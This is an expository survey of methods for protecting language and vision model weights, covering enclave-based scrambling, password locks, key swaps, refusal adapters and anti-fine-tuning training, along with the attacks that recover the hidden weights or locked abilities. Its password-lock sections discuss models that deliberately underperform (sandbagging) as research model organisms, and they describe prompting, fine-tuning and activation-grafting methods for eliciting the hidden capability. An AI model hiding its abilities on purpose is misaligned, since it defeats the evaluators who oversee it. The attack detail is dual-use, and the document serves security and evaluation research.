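The mask protects the signals, but if the model was fine-tuned from a public one, an attacker who knows the public model can still recover the secret order of the columns from the reordered weights. Each column of a weight matrix is a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Reordering the columns or multiplying them by positive numbers does not change the arrows' directions, and fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly. The attacker can therefore match each scrambled column to the public column that points in nearly the same direction.

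Wang and colleagues presented this attack, ArrowMatch, in *Game of Arrows* (2025). It also needs a small number of the victim's answers to work out the lengths. They showed that it applied to five widely used designs, and proposed ArrowCloak as a remedy. ArrowCloak stretches each column wᵢ and adds a multiple of a secret arrow v before reordering:

w̄ᵢ = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

The numbers pᵢ and qᵢ differ from column to column, but v is the same for the whole matrix. The scrambled columns no longer point in their original directions, and ArrowMatch did little better than an attacker who saw only the model's answers. Using a single v also keeps the enclave's work small, since it has to calculate the effect of only one arrow.

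### Masks that repeat

Two attacks in 2026 exploited shortcuts of this kind. In February, *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) examined how an enclave could produce the masks in TransLinkGuard quickly enough. A fresh mask for every signal would be secure, but calculating mW takes as much work as the multiplication the enclave is trying to avoid. With fresh masks, Llama-3 8B would take 187 seconds to produce the first word of an answer to a 128-token prompt. If the enclave prepares ten masks and their effects in advance and mixes them in random proportions, the wait falls to 3.61 seconds.

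Ten masks can disturb a signal in only ten directions, no matter how the enclave mixes them, and the signals at this point in Llama-3 8B have 14,336 dimensions. An attacker who learns those ten directions can filter them out and see the secret order in what remains. The attack requires full control of the machine outside the enclave and the ability to send chosen inputs to the masking step. Unlike ArrowMatch, it does not require a public version of the model.

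Saini and colleagues recovered one secret order of Llama-3 8B in about 6 minutes with 14,346 inputs, so the 32 layers would take hours. For a model with 405 billion parameters, one order took about 100 minutes. The reconstructed 8B model scored 82.34% on a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original, and ran 13 times as fast as the protected version because it no longer needed the enclave. Using more masks delayed the attack but did not prevent it. Using a random selection of masks each time did not prevent it either.

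The researchers ran the attack on their own simulation of TransLinkGuard with prepared masks, not on a product. They argue that any practical version for large models would need this shortcut. An enclave with enough time or computing power to calculate fresh masks would withstand this particular attack.

One possible defence is to check the graphics processor's results and stop if any look wrong. Two other systems, Soter and TSQP, do this by inserting test inputs with known answers among the real ones. But these test inputs are also random combinations of a small prepared set. Saini and colleagues could tell them from the real inputs after watching the traffic for a while, so an attacker could answer the tests correctly and tamper with the results for the real inputs.

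The attack of August 2026 needs much less access. In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) broke ArrowCloak using only the scrambled weights and the public model the owner had started from, without querying the protected model or using any training data.

An attacker can undo ArrowCloak by estimating the arrow v and removing it. The columns of an ordinary weight matrix point in many directions, but once every column contains some of the same v, that direction stands out and a standard calculation can find it. In the most difficult layer, the estimate was off by 0.032 degrees. With v removed, the columns again resemble those of the public model, and the attacker can match them as before.

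The attack returned 99.92% to 100% of the columns to their original positions across six models for text, pictures and image generation. The three rebuilt classifiers matched the predictions of the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs, and their accuracy was within 1.59 percentage points of the originals'. The whole attack on BERT, an older language model, took less than 12 seconds.

Wang and colleagues had argued mathematically that ArrowCloak was secure by linking it to learning with errors, a problem that cryptographers believe is hard and use as a basis for encryption. For the argument to work, they would have had to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve learning with errors. Liu and colleagues point out that Wang's group had only rewritten ArrowCloak's equation in the notation of learning with errors. The rewritten problem also lacks the independent random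 numbers that make learning with errors hard. In BERT, the differences between the private and public weights passed ArrowCloak's own statistical checks in all 73 layers, but the attack still recovered every column's position.

An owner could add more secret arrows, but the enclave must then calculate the effect of each. Liu and colleagues measured this trade-off on BERT with a two-answer task. The last column compares the enclave's additional arithmetic with the arithmetic needed to do the protected multiplications entirely inside the enclave.

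| Secret arrows | Columns put back in place | Agreement with the original | Enclave's arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.00% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100.00% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100.00% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100.00% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

With 512 arrows, the stolen model agrees with the original about as often as a coin toss would, so the protection works. But with that many, the graphics processor no longer saves the enclave any arithmetic.

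### Which scrambling could be secure

In September 2026, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, asked whether combining the existing methods would give better protection. They showed that the weight scrambling in seven published designs, including NNSplitter, TransLinkGuard and ArrowCloak, consists of only four operations. The owner can change a few individual weights (S), add a mask confined to a few directions (L), rescale the columns (D) or reorder them (Π). However many times and in whatever order the owner applies these, the result can be written as

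scrambled W = (W + S + L) · D · Π

Stacking many rounds of reordering and rescaling is no stronger than applying each operation once, as long as the masks stay small enough to need little computation. Two reorderings in a row are equivalent to a single reordering, and two rescalings are equivalent to a single rescaling. Rescaling after a reordering gives the same result as a different rescaling before it, so repeated rounds merge into one.

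All four operations leave the directions of the columns largely readable. Reordering and rescaling do not turn the columns, changing a few entries turns them only slightly, and a mask with few directions leaves the rest of the space untouched. Zhou and colleagues built an attack called Collapse against all four operations combined. It needs the public starting model, less than 1% as much labelled data as the owner used, and at least four differently scrambled copies of the same weights. An enclave produces those copies if it changes its keys regularly, as several designs do to improve security. The attacker can then compare the copies to find the parts that stay the same, which belong to the model.

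Tests of Collapse covered BERT, an image model and two small Qwen language models. The copied models' average score over ten combinations of model and task was between 89.97% and 90.63% against every defence, compared with 91.11% for an attacker who had the unprotected weights. In a detailed test on BERT, the attack found the individually changed weights with about 99% accuracy by comparing them with the public model.

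Zhou and colleagues then proposed two operations that do change the directions. One replaces each column with a mixture of two or more original columns, and the other mixes the rows as well. Both require little computation because each mixture combines only a few columns or rows. Against this extended scrambling, Collapse produced models with an average accuracy of 62.23%, about what an attacker would get by fine-tuning the public model and ignoring the scrambled weights.

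This is weak evidence that the new scrambling is secure. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adapt Collapse to the new operations. ArrowCloak, too, resisted the attack that existed when it appeared. Averaging across tasks also obscures some leakage. On one task, the smaller Qwen model rebuilt from the scrambled weights scored 66.94%, against 51.17% for fine-tuning the public model alone.

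That comparison figure is suspiciously low. The task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative, so guessing gives about 50%. BERT scored 58.20% under the same conditions, but 1% of the training set is more than 600 sentences, and fine-tuning BERT on several hundred labelled reviews normally gives well over 80%. The simulated attacker was apparently bad at fine-tuning, which exaggerates the value of the stolen weights under the old defences and may make the new defence look stronger than it is.

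The enclave could hide the weights completely by adding an independent random number to each one, but removing the effect of those numbers would take as much work as the original multiplication. Every scheme that saves work gives the scrambling some regular structure, and each successful attack has worked by finding that structure. These papers don't prove that a scrambling can't be both efficient and secure. None of the attacks breaks the enclave itself. They all assume that the hardware works perfectly, and they don't try to read secrets from its timing or power use.

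The savings may also be smaller in practice than calculated. In Zhou and colleagues' prototype, one block of BERT protected by ArrowCloak took 923 milliseconds to run, and the graphics processor was computing for only 6 of them. Most of the time was spent moving data in and out of the enclave and unscrambling it. The prototype's enclave code was in Python, a slow language, so a product would run faster.

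### A wrong key with chosen effects

Designers of locks generally want a wrong key to produce useless answers. *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* (2023) describes how an attacker can find a wrong key that makes a locked chip's network misclassify one chosen kind of input while it handles most others normally. The attacker can search for such a key because each wrong key produces the same errors every time.

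The weights do not change, so an owner who checks the model file for tampering will find nothing wrong. The attacker must be able to load a key into the chip, which requires different access from copying the weights. The result also means that a key can determine how a model behaves as well as whether it works. A developer would need this property to tie a model's values to a key.

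## Language models that respond to a password

The key to a language model can be text in the prompt, so a password lock doesn't need a special chip, a secure enclave or a change to the architecture. The owner fine-tunes the model on examples with and without the password and gets an ordinary file of weights. The method comes from backdoor attacks, in which someone trains a model to misbehave whenever a secret trigger phrase appears, but in a password lock the trigger makes the model give good answers.

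### Training with and without the password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, use the plainest version of this method. They collect two sets of answers to the same kind of question, one from a strong model and one from a much weaker model. The training set then contains two kinds of example:

- question → weak answer
- password + question + password → strong answer

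Which answers the model imitates depends only on the password. Without the password, a model with 7 billion weights writes faulty code like that of a model with 1 billion.

The default can also be a refusal. In *Identity Lock*, Su, Gao and colleagues (2025) put the phrase "Hey! SylphicMind!" in front of 90% of their training questions and kept the correct answers. They left the other 10% of the questions unchanged but replaced the answers with "Sorry, I don't know," because training on correct answers to those questions would teach the model to answer everyone. A refusal reveals the lock to the user, unlike a weak answer, which looks like the best the model can do.

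### SudoLM

*SUDOLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) locks only part of a model's knowledge. The model answers ordinary questions for everyone, but it refuses questions on a privileged topic unless the system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's text) contains a key of ten random tokens.

They train it with direct preference optimisation, which takes two answers to the same question and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. For a privileged question x asked with the key λ, the preferred answer y₁ is a detailed reply and the rejected answer y₂ is a refusal. The loss is

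L_priv = −log σ( β log [f(y₁|λ,x) / f₀(y₁|λ,x)] − β log [f(y₂|λ,x) / f₀(y₂|λ,x)] )

Here f is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and f₀ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the starting model. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how much a change in these probabilities affects the loss. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the detailed reply and halves that of the refusal, the loss falls to 0.22 when β is 1.

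The loss for public questions, L_pub, has the same form but leaves out the key, and the full objective is L_priv + L_pub. The printed formulas omit privileged questions asked without the key, for which the preferred answer is a refusal. The description of the training data includes these questions, and the model could hardly learn to refuse without them.

In one test, the privileged topic was medicine. GPT-4 scored the answers of a locked Llama3-8B at 92.5 when the model had the key, compared with 91.8 when it was fine-tuned in the ordinary way on the same medical data. Across medical and ordinary questions, the locked model correctly answered or refused 99.8% of the time. Its score on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, fell from 65.2% to 63.9%.

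In the other test, the model had to keep facts about 20 invented authors private. It answered or refused correctly 94.75% of the time, but a model that never refused would have scored 90.91%, because few of the questions called for a refusal.

The original Llama3-8B scored 81.2 on the medical questions, and anyone can download it. An outsider who is refused can use the public model instead, so the lock protects only the 11 points that the extra training added.

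### Guessing the password

Liu and colleagues tested SudoLM only against guessed keys. They tried ten random keys at each of three lengths, and the model refused every time. Llama2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁵ keys of ten tokens, so ten guesses had almost no chance of including the right one. The test does show that not every meaningless string unlocks the model.

Passwords made of real words are easier to guess than invented ones. Su and colleagues locked a Llama model with the word "Vivid" and then tried "Bright", "Lively" and "Vibrant". Each made the model answer more than 99% of the questions, with about 60% accuracy, probably because language models represent words with similar meanings in similar ways. The unrelated word "Spark" also unlocked the model for a third of the questions. The invented name "SylphicMind" worked better as a password. Two near-synonyms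 failed almost completely, but a third, "EtherealMind", unlocked the model for 99.81% of the questions.

Su and colleagues wanted to protect companies that fine-tune a model on someone else's server and then have its access code stolen. They locked six open models and OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o mini so that each would refuse queries that lacked a secret phrase. A thief with only the access code would have to guess the phrase by sending queries, and a run of refusals would reveal the attempt. Most of the open models answered fewer than 5% of questions without the phrase. GPT-4o mini answered 1% of multiple-choice questions without it, but 19.45% of medical enquiries, so the lock worked less well in conversation. The lock also sometimes made the models less accurate for customers. Mistral-7B's accuracy on one set of English questions fell from 50.74% to 36.25%.

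### Restoring the ability with a few examples

Greenblatt and colleagues instead locked abilities to see whether fine-tuning would reveal them to someone without the password. They did this because developers' tests for dangerous abilities might fail to bring out an ability that a model has. Their experiments are also the main test of how long a password lock lasts once an attacker has the weights.

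| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B |
| Competition mathematics | 12,500 | DeepSeek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B |
| Explaining mistakes in code | 3,726 | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B |
| MMLU exam questions | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B |

The simulated attacker fine-tuned the locked model on correct answers and never used the password. On the three tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden ability, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, probably because each answer is a single letter, from which the model learns much less than from a page of code. Fine-tuning brought accuracy close to its level with the password on every task except explaining mistakes. For that task, the locked model had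 learned its good answers through reinforcement learning, and the reference explanations used as demonstrations were harder for it to imitate.

Poor demonstrations restored less ability. Locked models trained on answers from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model, did better than Llama-7B but often remained far below their full ability, no matter how many examples the attacker used. Even training on the weak model's own answers raised accuracy slightly on two of the four tasks.

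An attacker without demonstrations can use reinforcement learning, as long as they can tell right answers from wrong ones. In one version, the model attempts 640 problems, the attacker keeps the 64 best answers and trains on them, and the cycle repeats 50 times. This restored most of the ability to code and to explain mistakes. It worked poorly in mathematics, where the model was imitating Pythia-1B and so produced almost no correct answers to reward. Reinforcement learning failed on a model trained to output random tokens by default, because there were no good answers to reward.

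That failure suggests that a lock would be stronger if the locked model were never right, since occasional right answers give the attacker a place to start. But this design would not stop someone with a few good demonstrations. Nobody can train a language model to program from one example, so the from-scratch baseline is close to zero here, and almost everything the attacker recovers comes from the stolen weights.

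### Hidden abilities and removed abilities

Training in one subject also unlocked others. Greenblatt and colleagues gave the attacker 512 demonstrations from a single domain, such as one branch of mathematics or only the easy problems. This usually raised accuracy across all domains as much as training on a mix of domains did, although the results on MMLU depended on the subject. In a model locked on both coding and mathematics, training on either one also unlocked the other. Giving each domain its own password did not prevent this. It also made the locks work less well even before the attacker's training, because the models did better without the password and worse with it.

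A handful of algebra solutions cannot teach a model to write programs, so this result would be hard to explain if locking had removed the abilities. Locking leaves them in the weights and adds a rule about when to use them, and a small amount of training can change that rule. The rule also appears to be fairly general. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that the difference between right and wrong answers is more prominent inside the model than that between right answers in, for example, biology and law, so a demonstration in one subject moves the model towards right answers in other subjects too. However, demonstrations from subjects that the locking had not covered were not very effective.

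Because fine-tuning often makes only shallow changes, a lock might be harder to remove if the model were trained with it from the start. The researchers tested this with small networks of 18 million weights that applied simple functions to short rows of digits. They trained some networks with the password from the beginning and locked others only after training. Unlocking the networks trained with the password from the beginning took two to four times as many examples, but still only a small number.

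Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to build locks that resist fine-tuning. An owner who tried could build a more resistant lock, but SudoLM and *Identity Lock* train their locks in much the same way and include no defence against fine-tuning.

### Attacks that do not need the password or much training

Fine-tuning isn't always the best attack. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares several attacks on Mistral models, some with an ordinary password lock and others with a lock strengthened by circuit breaking. Circuit breaking trains a model so that its internal signals become disordered when it starts a protected task. The table gives accuracy after each attack.

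| Attack | Password, base model | Password, chat model | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.84% | 51.35% | 26.76% | 28.11% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.16% | 17.78% | 58.43% | 29.41% |
| Fine-tuning low-rank adapters | 39.24% | 21.46% | 55.19% | 33.95% |
| The paper's own method | 52.27% | 51.62% | 57.08% | 39.19% |

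On the password-locked models, fine-tuning did much worse than putting five solved examples in the prompt. Its results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 points over five runs on the base model. A failed fine-tuning attempt is therefore weak evidence that a lock is strong. After circuit breaking strengthened the lock, the examples failed on the base model but fine-tuning worked. An attacker can try both methods, so the strengthened lock gave real protection only on the chat model.

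Other attacks edit the model's internal signals while it runs. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that one such attack worked as well as fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. On another group's locked models, it recovered 99% of the hidden ability in one Mistral model and 94% in another, but only 44% in Gemma-2-9B. On code, it worked with specialised models but was unreliable with a general one.

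*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes a related attack that stores a model's internal signals for a text containing a password and inserts them when the model processes an ordinary question. A wrong password in that text recovered the ability as fully as the right one. Using only the first few tokens of the right password recovered part of the ability, and longer pieces recovered more. The lock in these models could therefore be partly opened, unlike an ordinary computer password check, which accepts only the exact string.

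### Moving the key from the prompt into the weights

El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, argue that a password is weak because anyone can write in the prompt. Their key is a list of attention heads (the units that make up a block's attention part) and single neurons to swap between layers, which affects about 5% of the weights. The public can use the released model as a normal language model, and someone with the key can make the swaps to give it extra abilities.

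Swapping the weights of a finished model would ruin it, so the owner must train both arrangements from the beginning. In this first stage, training updates the 5% of weights using only the keyed arrangement and the other weights using both, so the public arrangement comes to rely little on the 5%. In the second stage, the owner trains only the 5% on private data in the keyed arrangement, with a penalty for any change in the public model's answers. If one training step in 20 includes the keyed arrangement, the first stage takes about 5% more computation.

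The models were small, with 180 and 650 million weights. The smaller one learned 400 invented biographies, which it recalled perfectly with the key and not at all without it. An attacker then fine-tuned the public arrangement on half of the biographies for up to 100 epochs. The model memorised that half but got none of the other half right, as would a model that had never seen any of them. El Feghali and colleagues contrast this with password-locked models, where training on part of the locked material unlocks the rest. They did not lock the same biographies behind a password, but the contrast fits what Greenblatt and colleagues found.

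Accuracy also stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of the key's swaps, whereas with many locks on image classifiers it rises gradually. But an attacker would probably watch the loss, which can improve well before any answer is exactly right. The private training also changed the size of the weights, which let a simple detector partly identify the ones that the key moves. El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only three attacks, did not try a structured search for the swaps and have no proof of security.

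### K-OTG

*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) combines a password with scrambling of the model's last hidden state, the list of numbers from which it calculates the next token. The model is trained on paired examples, learning to give the normal answer when a key precedes the prompt and to output a block marker when there is no key. General questions, code and mathematics have separate keys.

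When the model runs, a small program called a hook sits just before the output layer. For each request it builds a scramble from three operations:

T = P · S · H₁H₂H₃

P reorders the numbers, S flips some of their signs, and each H reflects the whole list as if in a mirror. A secret on the server and a fresh random number determine these operations, so the scramble changes with every request. Each operation has an exact inverse, and a correct key makes the hook apply the inverse of T. Without a key, the output layer receives scrambled numbers and cannot produce sensible text.

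As written, the equations would spoil an authorised customer's answers too, because they apply the inverse of the scramble to signals that were never scrambled. Yet the answers in Khan's test were identical under five different random numbers, so the working code must either cancel the scramble or skip it. In both cases, the weights are in normal order, and the scramble exists only in the software around them.

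Khan tested Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion. Each key worked for its own kind of task on at least 91% of prompts and for another kind on at most 10%. Without a key, the scores for summaries and mathematics were zero, but in normal service the program returns the block marker without running the model, so those zeros are weak evidence of what the scramble does. On school mathematics problems, the keyed Llama scored 66.7%, against 94.4% for the original model. The test sets had only about 20 items each, so this difference could be a serious loss or chance. The hook also slowed both models by about 40%.

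Khan assumes that the attacker cannot remove the hook or learn the server's secret. A white-box attacker can delete the hook, which leaves an ordinary password lock that training on a few demonstrations can undo. This is an inference from the design, since Khan did not test removing the hook or fine-tuning without the key. Khan also does not claim that the method resists someone who has a valid key and trains a copy on the model's answers. For that case, Khan recommends query limits and watermarks.

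### When a password gets out

SudoLM has one fixed key for all customers, so a single leak ends the protection. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation, because credentials often need replacing and the model learned its key in training. An owner who runs the model on a server can retrain it and withdraw the old version. But if customers have the weights, existing copies will keep accepting the old key. The swap key of El Feghali and colleagues has the same weakness, although it is much harder to guess.

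After a leak, Khan advises changing the keys and the server's random seeds. The seeds are easy to change, but a new text key would require more training because the key is part of the training data. Khan prefers to let the server decide who is authorised, so that customers never handle a key.

Su and colleagues argue that even a leaked phrase would prevent a thief from setting up a rival service, because the phrase contains the model's name and the thief would have to include it in every query. This would not be much of an obstacle, since the rival's software could add the phrase to each prompt without customers seeing it.

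### Locket

*LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) drops the password. It is designed for a company that sells access to a chatbot and charges extra for features such as mathematics or coding. The company already knows from a customer's account which features they have paid for, so the server attaches a low-rank adapter for each of the others that makes the model refuse requests to use it. The original weights never change, and each adapter is about 1.6% of the size of the model.

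Each adapter is trained to make the model refuse requests for one feature while keeping its answers to general questions close to the original model's. To prepare for hostile prompts, the training repeatedly searches for the small change to the model's internal signals that would make it most likely to answer, and then adjusts the adapter so that the model refuses despite that change.

When several adapters are combined, the model tends to refuse too much, and in early tests it answered every prompt with a string of apologies. He and his colleagues therefore limit the adapters' combined strength. In each layer, they measure the most that any single adapter can stretch a signal and set the limit at about 0.8 times that amount. If the combined adapters exceed the limit, the server scales them down to it.

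They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on mathematics, database queries, summaries and MMLU. The models refused every request for a locked feature, and scores on unlocked features fell by at most 7 percentage points. Llama-3-8B's accuracy in mathematics fell from 28% to 21%, a loss of a quarter, when the server locked database queries and MMLU. MMLU contains mathematics questions, so training a model to refuse MMLU also makes it less likely to answer other mathematics questions.

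Hostile prompts made the models answer at most 5% of the time, even when the attacker had prepared the prompts on an exact local copy of the model. The same attacks succeeded up to 97% of the time against a password lock that He and colleagues trained for comparison. Most of the difference probably comes from training against disturbances, which the password lock lacked. The researchers counted any reply without words such as "sorry" as a success for the attacker, even if it was wrong.

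All these results assume that the attacker has only black-box access. He et al. acknowledge that an attacker who has the weights can reactivate locked features by fine-tuning. Someone who stole the server's files would not need to fine-tune, because the server stores the complete original model and detaching an adapter takes 0.02 seconds.

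## Who can retrain a locked network

Owners usually keep training a model after selling it, for new customers or new kinds of data. This training can undo a use lock even when the owner does it. Wang and colleagues designed AdaLoc, described in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, to keep working after the owner updates the model. Other researchers have built retraining locks, which let anyone run the model but are meant to make fine-tuning difficult for outsiders.

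### How an update undoes a lock

Wang and colleagues demonstrated the problem on ResNet-152, a large image network that started from public weights trained on ImageNet. They locked it for MNIST with AdvParams, NNSplitter and CoreLocker, their own earlier lock, which disables influential channels. They then fine-tuned the locked networks on three other datasets. The table shows accuracy without the key after this fine-tuning, together with AdaLoc's results.

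| Lock | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvParams | 87.19% | 91.80% | 87.01% |
| NNSplitter | 90.29% | 93.40% | 86.20% |
| CoreLocker | 81.71% | 80.07% | 76.26% |
| AdaLoc | 10.01% | 10.00% | 1.02% |

The earlier locks damage a small part of the network and leave the rest intact. Fine-tuning all the weights on a large dataset repairs the damaged part while the network learns the new task. An owner can prevent this by unlocking the network before training and relocking it afterwards, but must then send every customer a complete new copy.

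### Updating only the key

AdaLoc makes the key the only part of the network that ever changes:

1. In each layer, the owner adds up the absolute values of the weights in every filter or neuron.
2. The 5% with the largest sums go into the key, along with the weights in the next layer that receive their output.
3. The owner sets all these weights to zero in the distributed copy and keeps their true values in an enclave.
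4. To adapt the model to a new task, the owner fine-tunes only the weights in the key and sends out their new values.

With the key, the adapted ResNet-152 scored 92.60% on Fashion-MNIST, 91.26% on CIFAR-10 and 88.88% on CIFAR-100. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights gave 93.07%, 94.27% and 87.35%. Accuracy depended heavily on which weights were trained. On CIFAR-100, it was 28.57% when Wang and colleagues trained a random 5% instead, and 10.31% when they trained the smallest 5%.

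The proposed explanation is a limit on the gradients. A weight's gradient is proportional to the signal it receives from the preceding neuron, and a neuron with small incoming weights can send only a small signal. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore tends to change the weights after such neurons very little, so freezing those weights has little effect. The argument gives only an upper limit, but the reported measurements agree with it, since the neurons with the largest weights also changed most during ordinary fine-tuning.

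Language models gave less consistent results. When classifying tweets by sentiment, DeBERTa scored 66.20% when only the key was trainable and 74.50% when all the weights were. Wang and colleagues nevertheless call the two methods indistinguishable on every network they tested. On QNLI, a yes-or-no task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, BERT scored 62.68% when only the key was updated and 61.38% with full fine-tuning. BERT normally reaches about 90% on this task, so the fully fine-tuned model was badly trained, and matching its score is weak evidence that updating the key works as well as full fine-tuning.

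AdaLoc's key is also far larger than NNSplitter's few hundred weights. A ResNet-152 has about 60 million weights, so a key with 5% of them holds about 3 million, or 12 MB at the usual four bytes each. Wang and colleagues say an application has around 10 MB of secure memory available, and suggest storing the values at half precision or using a smaller key for easy tasks.

### What a thief could do with the other 95%

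The 1.02% figure on CIFAR-100 comes from an uneven comparison. Fine-tuning had changed all the weights in the networks with earlier locks, whereas the owner of the AdaLoc network changed only the key and then removed it. The result shows that the owner's updates leave the lock intact, but not what happens when a thief retrains the remaining weights.

Wang and colleagues tested that separately by fine-tuning the locked network on up to 20% of the training data, as a thief might. Accuracy rose no higher than 6.1% on CIFAR-100, 26.6% on CIFAR-10 and 28.3% on Fashion-MNIST. The researchers don't report results for a network trained from scratch, but one trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images would probably score around 80%, much higher than the fine-tuned stolen network.

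The zeros may explain why the attack did so badly. The gradient of a weight leading out of a neuron contains the neuron's output, and the gradient of a weight leading into it contains the outgoing weights. If the lock has set the weights on both sides to zero, both gradients can be zero, and training cannot restore the neuron. A thief could avoid this by first replacing the zeros with small random numbers.

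Wang and colleagues point out that anyone with the locked copy can see which weights are zero, so the owner gains nothing by hiding the list of their positions. A thief could therefore freeze the other weights and train only the missing ones, just as the owner does for every update. The thief would have to start without the true values, but Wang and colleagues' results show how much a network can learn through these weights alone. Their analysis does not cover attackers who exploit the rule for choosing the key.

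If the owner adapted the network directly from public ImageNet weights, an even simpler attack should work. The thief could copy the missing 5% of the weights from the public file, since the owner never changed the other 95%, and fine-tune the completed network. It would probably score far above 6.1% on CIFAR-100. The owner would lose little, because the thief would end up with a model that anyone can download, and everything the owner added would still be in the key.

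### Smaller outputs can still be right

Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that removing the key makes the network unusable. They consider a network whose weights are independent random numbers with an average of zero, and calculate an upper limit on the variance of its output. The main term in this limit multiplies together the variances of the weights in all L layers. Setting the largest fraction α of the weights in a layer to zero removes at least a share α of that layer's variance, so locking every layer multiplies the main term by at most

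(1 − α)ᴸ

With 5% of the weights hidden and 50 layers, the limit on the output's variance is multiplied by 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08. The typical size of an output is the square root of the variance, so its limit falls to about 28% of its former value.

A classifier chooses the class with the highest score, so shrinking all the scores by the same factor does not change its answer. If a picture scores 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for ship, shrinking the scores to 28% gives 1.12, 0.56 and 0.28, and the answer is still cat. An owner could produce the same reduction without hiding anything by multiplying every weight by 0.975, which lowers each layer's variance by 5%. In a network that has no biases and sets negative signals to zero, this shrinks all the final scores by the same factor, so accuracy does not change.

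The variance in the theorem is also the wrong one. It describes how much the output for one fixed picture would vary if someone drew the weights again at random, but a classifier is useless if its output hardly varies between pictures. The experiments are much better evidence that removing the key disables the network. Without the key, a vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 81.4% to 1.2%, and BERT's accuracy at sorting news stories into four topics fell from 87.2% to 25.3%.

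Anyone who has both the locked copy and the key has the whole model and can retrain any part of it. The owner chooses to update only the key, but nothing in the network prevents others from updating the rest. AdaLoc therefore controls who can run a model, but a developer who wants to let outsiders run it without being able to retrain it needs a different mechanism.

### SOPHON

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, tried to train a model so that it resists fine-tuning for tasks its owner has prohibited. They give the example of an image classifier that someone adapts to guess people's sexual orientation. The owner needs sample data for each prohibited task, and the finished model has no key. The method repeats two stages 800 times:

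1. The owner makes a temporary copy of the model and fine-tunes it for 50 steps on the prohibited task, with a randomly chosen learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per step). The owner measures how well the copy does after each step, and changes the original model so that such copies would do worse.
2. The owner trains the original model on its proper task, to repair any damage.

Together, these stages try to minimise

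μ · (loss on the proper task) − (loss on the prohibited task after simulated fine-tuning)

where μ sets the balance between the two aims. The usual loss for classifiers caused trouble in the first stage because its gradient grows as the answers get worse, so pushing it upwards made the training unstable. Deng and colleagues replaced it with functions whose gradients fade as the model approaches the intended failure. One of them makes the model bad at a single task, such as guessing race from a photograph. Another needs no labels and makes it bad at every task on that kind of picture.

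In the main test, the proper task was to recognise ten easy classes from ImageNet and the prohibited task was CIFAR-10. Protection lowered accuracy on the proper task from 99.6% to 96.2%. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the protected model's accuracy had risen only from 10.0% to 14.3%, while an unprotected model reached 84.8%. A new network trained from scratch reached 62.7%, so in this test a thief would have done far better to train a new network than to fine-tune the protected one.

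That result depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The simulated thief used Momentum. With three other optimisers, accuracy was still rising after 20 epochs, so Deng and colleagues trained for another 30. The protected model then averaged 78.8% accuracy with Adadelta and 75.6% with Adam, 10 to 13 points better than training from scratch. With Adagrad it averaged 49.8%, but the standard deviation over five runs was 32 points, so accuracy probably recovered in some runs and stayed low in others.

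Adam is a very common choice of optimiser, and the owner's simulations used it. But those simulations lasted only 50 steps, whereas 20 epochs take 5,000. SOPHON appears to place the model where learning starts very slowly, so an attacker can get past it by training for longer. Deng and colleagues estimate that beating the from-scratch baseline took about ten times as many epochs as training from scratch. That is a lot of extra computation for a large model, but it is much weaker protection than the figure of 14.3% suggests.

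### Why rescaling the weights is not enough

SOPHON protects a model against fine-tuning only on the tasks its owner lists. In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Sakamoto and three colleagues at Apple try to make fine-tuning harder for any task. They assume that the attacker knows exactly how the lock works, and they begin with simple locks that such an attacker can break.

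Suppose a network multiplies its input by a matrix W₁, sets negative numbers to zero and multiplies the result by W₂. The owner can divide W₁ by 100 and multiply W₂ by 100 without changing any answer. Training becomes much harder, because a tiny change to W₁ now has a hundred times the effect. In a small experiment with this scaling, plain gradient descent either diverged or stalled far from the solution, but Adam still reached it, more slowly. An attacker can also see that one matrix is far larger than the other and rescale them in seconds.

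The owner could instead use training to search for weights that are hard to train. Sakamoto and colleagues consider this self-defeating, because the owner would rely on gradient descent to find weights where gradient descent fails. They tried it on a small network for handwritten digits. None of their training runs found a hard-to-train version that gave the same answers, although rescaling produces such versions.

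### DLR-Lock

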